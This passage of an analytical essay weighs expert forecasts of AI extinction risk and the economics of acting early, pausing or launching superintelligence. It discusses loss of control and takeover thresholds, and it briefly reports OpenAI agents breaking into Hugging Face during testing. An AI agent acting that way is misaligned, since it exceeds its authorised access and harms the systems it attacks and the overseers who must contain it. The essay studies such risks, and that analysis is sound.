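The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording matters. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

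Estimates for even the same event depended on how the question was framed. Respondents' answers put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for the probability.

The questions about extinction had a similar problem. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51 per cent of the group asked about control put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, against 47 per cent of the group asked about any cause. The four-point gap could be random, but careful estimates should have produced a gap in the other direction.

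Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some questions made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He is right that this affects what the 5 per cent means, since a person who gives such machines only an even chance of ever existing would have to halve it. But the assumption can't be the main reason for the result, because the questions about extinction didn't include it and their median answers were still 5 or 10 per cent.

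Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. This is a stronger objection, because a probability of extinction from someone who hasn't had to describe how it would happen is weak evidence that it could. Tests of what models can do in a laboratory or on a computer network are better evidence.

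Published estimates also refer to different events, so averaging them makes little sense. The table includes a 2022 forecasting exercise that Grace and colleagues cite. Some participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world events.

| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, if machines can do every task | Long run | Median 5% |
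| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Nanda, 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

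AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. UCL invited 99,516 and analysed answers from 4,260 of them, or about 4 per cent. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation from AI Impacts and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She also points out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

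Grace and colleagues found that most groups had replied at similar rates and that senior researchers gave much the same probabilities as junior ones. These findings answer part of Mitchell's objection, but they can't show whether worried people were more likely to reply than unworried colleagues of the same rank. Of those who replied, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Even if people who thought so were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among those invited would be about 41 per cent, which is still a large minority.

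Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members see AI as a threat to human existence. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. The UCL team, in its paper, urges policymakers to work on present harms instead of speculating about future ones. The researchers' motives don't invalidate either survey, but each team chose a question that suited its view of the problem.

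Commercial interests are harder to interpret. A company that calls its product dangerous makes it sound powerful but also invites regulation. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Employees who own shares have a reason to play down the danger.

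Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in videos that their fears were sincere, not marketing. They also said that the laboratories celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution, so speaking out is unlikely to help anyone's career. But the speakers could be sincere and still misjudge how likely the danger is. They may also be unrepresentative, because Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected the videos, and people who think the danger is exaggerated had little reason to take part.

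### Forecasts that can be checked

The 2023 respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do 39 particular tasks. They gave 33 of these tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The other six included solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. About three years later, OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, the Navier-Stokes problem, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. These results suggest that researchers can badly underestimate progress on checkable tasks, though they don't discredit the other 38 forecasts.

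Other forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three quarters of the same forecasters gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence a probability of more than 10 per cent. Their accuracy on the tests doesn't show that these estimates are reliable, because predicting next year's test scores largely means extending a trend, and forecasters have no such trend to use for human extinction.

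Dietterich complained that survey respondents don't analyse the risks carefully and don't have to justify their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, partly meets this objection. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and, over three surveys, wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

Some of the forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute can soon be checked. In spring 2026 it asked people to predict the longest software task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median predictions of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In 2022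 they had given extinction a much lower probability than the AI experts had, so a person can expect rapid progress without expecting it to cause extinction.

If a forecaster often gives a 5 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about one in 20 of those days. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecast.

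Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 50 per cent chance over ten years and another gives it 1 per cent, with the risk spread evenly over time. If you start out thinking each is equally likely to be right, five years of survival should lower your confidence in the pessimist only from 50 to 42 per cent. If the danger comes mainly from models that nobody has built yet, those five years are even weaker evidence.

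### Disagreement and ignorance

AI researchers disagree about how fast models will improve, and new measurements can settle much of that disagreement. They can also estimate what would happen after AI took over its own development, but they have little basis for those estimates, like doctors giving a survival rate for a disease nobody has seen before. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

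Surveying more people doesn't reduce this ignorance. AI Impacts had nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, which made its estimate of average opinion more precise. As Grace and colleagues point out, the respondents didn't necessarily agree more, and a precise average can still be wrong. Karanam says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the UCL team's answers are valuable because they show how the people closest to the technology see its risks. The team didn't expect them to predict anything.

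Surveys are good evidence of what researchers think, which is enough to refute the common claims that only a few eccentrics take extinction seriously and that AI researchers as a group expect it. Researchers' support for more safety work is clearer than their estimates of the risk. In 2023, 70 per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. People can agree on that whether they put the risk at 2 per cent or 10 per cent.

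These estimates are too uncertain to support more exact calculations. Multiplying 5 per cent by eight billion people gives 400 million expected deaths, while the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent gives about 30 million. Both totals are enormous, but we can't reliably choose between them using the surveys, and the true figure could be outside that range.

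## Is it right to act on the possibility before the question is settled?

Some decisions about AI don't depend on whether the chance of a catastrophe is nearer 0.4 per cent or 10 per cent, which surveys can't establish. A householder can sensibly buy fire insurance without knowing the chance of a fire, as long as the premium is small compared with the value of the house. Measures against AI risk are harder to judge than insurance, because a badly designed law can make things worse and slowing AI down would also delay its benefits.

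### The case for not waiting

In his 2024 blog post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers several groups of sceptics. He tells those who say AI lacks true intelligence that the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, however it works inside. He tells those who expect human-level AI only in many decades that nobody knows when it will come, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and a dangerous system is four years away, a government that waits for more evidence will be too late.

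Bengio argues that, with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. A critic could object that anyone with a frightening enough story could then demand action until somebody disproved it. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, is unsure who has the burden of proof. Someone who claims that a machine will outdo people at everything ought to show that it can. But if a trend has held while LLMs grew a millionfold in scale, someone who expects it to stop may also need to explain why.

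Carlini recommends "very wide error bars". He wouldn't be surprised if LLMs beat human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they became only cheaper and somewhat better. To illustrate the second possibility, he cites the American space programme, whose share of government spending rose about fortyfold in seven years. Funding then fell, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, though anyone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected people on Mars. He also asks doubters to name in advance something that LLMs will never do, and to change their minds if an LLM does it. One of his candidates was producing new knowledge, which LLMs have since done in mathematics. Progress could still plateau, but it would now do so at a higher level.

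Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that basic disagreements about AI's future and safety won't end until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now. In an interview that Reed summarised, Irving added that all the evidence for companies' safety methods comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. The methods might fail on a system more capable than the people overseeing it, and nobody can test that before such a system exists.

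Irving's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies is less convincing, though his argument about timing works without it. He says he isn't claiming precision and is pointing to how many questions remain open. But ignorance alone doesn't justify a probability of one half, since someone equally ignorant about ten possible outcomes could give each a tenth.

Acting on thin evidence has dangers too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly, so policymakers may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report itself is an example. It used evidence from before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. Five months after publication, OpenAI's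 agents broke into Hugging Face. The conclusion may still have been right, since people did stop the agents, but the evidence behind it was soon out of date.

### A rule for early action

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Early action pays if

p × L × (a − w) > C

Here p is the probability of the loss, L is its size and C is the cost of acting. The variable a is the share of the loss that people avert by acting now, and w is the share they would avert by acting later.

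Suppose p is 1 per cent, L is 100, a is 0.5 and w is 0.1. Early action is then worth up to 0.01 × 100 × 0.4, or 0.4, in the same units as L. If its downsides amount to 0.1, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.25 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should therefore both act early.

A great danger doesn't by itself justify acting now. If later action would avert 0.45 of the loss instead of 0.1, acting now is worth only 0.05, although the danger is the same. Irreversibility matters because it lowers w, as when a company publishes a model's weights and can't recall the copies. Bengio's point about slow treaties and Irving's about late evidence are also reasons to think w is low. The opposite worry in the evidence dilemma is that a may be low. If a hasty law averts a tenth of the loss but blocks a better law that would have averted three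 tenths, then a − w is negative, and acting early does harm even if it costs nothing.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) does a similar calculation in dollars. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. If a − w is 0.4, the justified spending falls to about 2 per cent. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year makes sense even if future generations are given no weight.

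For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to fight Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. This suggests how much people will pay to avoid a risk of that size. But governments in 2020 knew which disease they were fighting, while it is unclear how much another billion dollars of AI research would reduce the risk.

Jones's calculation doesn't rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Longtermists give those people great weight and often cite them when arguing for preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democratic government couldn't adopt as policy. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on prevention than governments now spend.

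### When delay costs too much

If early action slows AI down, it also postpones the benefits. The rule then becomes

p × L × (a − w) > C + B

where B is the expected value of the benefits that people give up. In the example, early action was worth 0.4. If it costs 0.1 and means a year's delay that gives up benefits worth 0.2, it still pays. If the delay lasts two years and the second year costs as much as the first, the total is 0.5 and it no longer does.

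Bengio accepts that benefits belong in the calculation, but he would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's death. Someone who already has cancer may die during that delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths. Reducing the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. On these figures, a year's delay is justified only if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least 0.08 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure whether a delay would achieve it.

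### Why unlimited stakes break the rule

The rule multiplies p by L, so it gives absurd results if L can grow without limit. Suppose p is one in a trillion and L is 100 trillion. With a − w still at 0.4, early action is worth 40, a hundred times as much as when the danger had a 1 per cent chance. Under this rule, a large enough loss justifies any sacrifice, however small the probability, as long as it is above zero.

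Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) turns this into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a magical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. That works out to 1,000 extra days on average, so Pascal hands over his wallet even though he is nearly certain that he will get nothing.

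The economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People estimate the range of possible disasters from limited data, so they can't rule out extreme ones. Suppose a loss of 100 has a 1 per cent chance, a loss of 200 is half as likely, a loss of 400 half as likely again, and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each doubling instead made the loss a quarter as likely, the possible losses would add 1, a half, a quarter and so on, for a total of 2.

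Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", people should give up any amount today to guarantee themselves a little in the future if two conditions hold. The first is that the probabilities of extreme losses fall slowly enough as the losses grow. The second is that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as people approach destitution. AI fits the first condition at least as well as the climate does, since there are even fewer data on its worst outcomes. Critics such as the economist William Nordhaus mostly reject the second condition.

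A ceiling on the loss L solves the problem. If only people now alive count, the worst loss is about eight billion lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is an expected loss of less than a hundredth of one life. Weitzman accepted that a ceiling would remove the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on where the ceiling is set. People who count future generations will set it much higher than people who don't.

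Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below one in 10,000 as zero. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and such men don't worry about it. But a daily risk of one in 10,000 adds up to 3.6 per cent over a year, so a company that ignored it each day would be ignoring a serious danger.

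For AI the best reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is slightly above the mortality risk of Covid-19, and it is more than a trillion times Pascal's one in a quadrillion. Such estimates are weak evidence, but they would have to be too high by an enormous factor for the mugger's reasoning to apply. That reasoning can still apply when a − w is tiny. One donation or one clause in a law may change the risk by a few parts in a billion, and somebody who defends such a step only by pointing to the size of L is reasoning as Pascal did.

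Unlimited benefits cause the same problem in the opposite direction. If superintelligence could bring an infinitely good future, even a tiny chance of that would justify building it at once, whatever the danger. If infinite loss and infinite gain are both possible, the expected value is undefined. So people who use unlimited stakes to argue for halting development have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't support racing to build superintelligence. Practically unbounded potential doesn't raise this problem, because it is still finite.

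### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

v < g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000, so v is about 6. Jones sets g at 10 per cent, five times the usual growth rate. If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10 and people should use the AI. If δ is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5 and they should switch it off at once. Jones says he made up both values of δ, but they show that a difference nobody can measure may decide the matter.

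Even if the extinction risk is only 1 per cent a year, people should eventually stop taking it, because as they get richer, extra consumption means less to them and their lives become more valuable. The number γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, without limit, but if γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling. The table assumes the 1 per cent annual risk except in the last column, which uses Jones's formulas to find the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption.

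| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Largest gamble for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 8% |

When γ is 2, Americans already have six sevenths of the satisfaction that consumption could ever bring, so unlimited wealth isn't worth more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be willing to take larger risks. Jones also finds that large risks can be acceptable even when γ is 2 or more, if AI makes people live longer. That benefit is measured in years of life, as the loss is, and doesn't shrink as people get richer.

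### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds on that exception. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. People have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

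(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

But people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, using the version of its model that counts distant years of life as much as near ones. The last column shows the risk remaining at launch.

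| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 20%, 50% or 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The waits differ, but in each of the lower three rows the launch comes at the same level of risk. That level is

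r = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400) and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and r is 19 per cent. The model therefore treats a launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody as the best available choice.

This result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people are equally likely to die in any year, so an average of 40 remaining years means that one person in 40 dies annually, or about 200 million people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives only about 62 million a year, because most people die old. With that death rate, 0.8 per cent, the formula gives a launch when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to about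 11 years. The best answer is somewhere in between, since today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise.

Bostrom also leaves out future generations, and he says a full answer would have to consider factors like these. For humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is that something else might destroy it first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives people more time to make AI safe but also prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, which a superintelligence might remove. If those dangers add up to 0.1 per cent a year, an invented figure, the same kind of calculation favours launching when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20 per cent. The best wait can therefore be months or decades, depending on whose lives are counted.

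In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates building AGI from putting it to general use. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, usually for a few months or years. This plan assumes that developers can study the system safely, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them. The plan also requires companies to pause when their product is most valuable. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he has less time to wait for AGI than most people.

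### What each course of action requires

People have proposed four main courses, which partly overlap. Each depends on different beliefs.

| Course | Beliefs it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, and act on warning signs | Signs come early and people respond to them | The first clear sign comes too late |
| Slow down | Extra time makes AI much safer, and rivals comply | Work moves to less careful developers |
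| Build resilience | Society can recover from most failures | One failure is permanent |
| Press ahead | The danger is small, or waiting hardly reduces it | Nobody can undo the result |

In 2024, Baum recommended that governments watch for the abilities an AI might need to take over and, if these appeared, consider stronger measures such as halting research until the danger was over. He thought extreme measures were premature until then. His example was a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, for a worldwide moratorium that governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Baum pointed out that the proposal could increase the risk of nuclear war.

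LLMs have since moved closer to a takeover on most of Baum's characteristics, so his method now supports stronger measures than it did in 2024. But he didn't specify how much change should trigger which response, so people can always decide to wait for a clearer sign. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) instead argues for a ban now. A ban on superintelligence could leave present models in use, but governments would still have to agree on which training runs come too close before anybody knows what a superintelligence would look like.

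In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal, with a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in different countries would scale up gradually and publish everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. A delay would reduce risk much more if people used it for research. A fourteen-year delay would cut a 20 per cent risk to under 5 per cent if safety work reduced the risk by 10 per cent a year, but only to about 17 per cent if it reduced the risk by 1 per cent a year. Geoffrey Irving wants to combine a slowdown with a much broader range of theoretical and experimental work, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*.

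Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less cooperative countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces and push the work into secret military programmes. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse a later one that they needed. Chips could also keep improving. If the computing available to a developer tripled every year during a three-year pause, the next model could use 27 times as much as the last, without the intermediate models that would have revealed problems. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but several apply mainly to a pause that covers only some countries or only the training of models.

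Resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour, needs the fewest assumptions about AI, because backups and quick repairs help against attackers of every kind. It suits hacking and fraud best, since people can still repair the damage. It offers less protection against a loss of control, from which people by definition can't recover.

In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues for pressing ahead because AI progress depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause. On this view, a temporary halt could become permanent, as it nearly did for Moon landings, and people would go on dying of old age. But the Moon landings earned no money, and if AI is anywhere near as valuable as wolajacy assumes, investors will have good reason to come back.

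A more moderate argument is that people can leave most problems for a superintelligence to solve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this as an objection to its own case for broad preparation. If superintelligence turns out badly enough, the reasoning goes, no other preparation will have mattered, and if it does what people want, it can handle the rest. This is a good reason to put alignment first, but it doesn't cover an engineered disease that somebody releases before any superintelligence exists, or a government that uses the first superintelligence to keep itself in power.

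### Steps that suit most beliefs

Some measures make sense whether the danger is large or small. Baum calls measures "win-wins" if they help with several problems and have no serious drawbacks. Faster software repairs and better checks on DNA orders fit this description. Independent tests of models and compulsory incident reports would also help, because they could reveal a danger in time or give people a better reason to stop worrying if there is none.

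Even people who want to move quickly need good tests. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its real risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stays the same, a system with an 80 per cent risk passes three tests in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a system with a 20 per cent risk and 73 per cent for one with a 10 per cent risk. Tests like these can therefore expose a very dangerous system, but passing them doesn't show that a system is safe. They are useful only if developers are willing to stop when a system fails.

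The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools that would let developers slow down together. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and Pachocki. Experts told her that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Companies would need a neutral way to check that the others were slowing down.

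In the rule for early action, such tools raise w, the share of the loss that people can still avert after waiting. This makes it safer to wait for better evidence, so the tools are useful to people who expect to need a slowdown and also to those who hope to avoid one. They could also give governments new powers of surveillance, which is a reason to limit inspections to the largest data centres. A government that doesn't yet know whether it wants a slowdown still has a reason to start developing and testing inspection methods now, because that work would take time.
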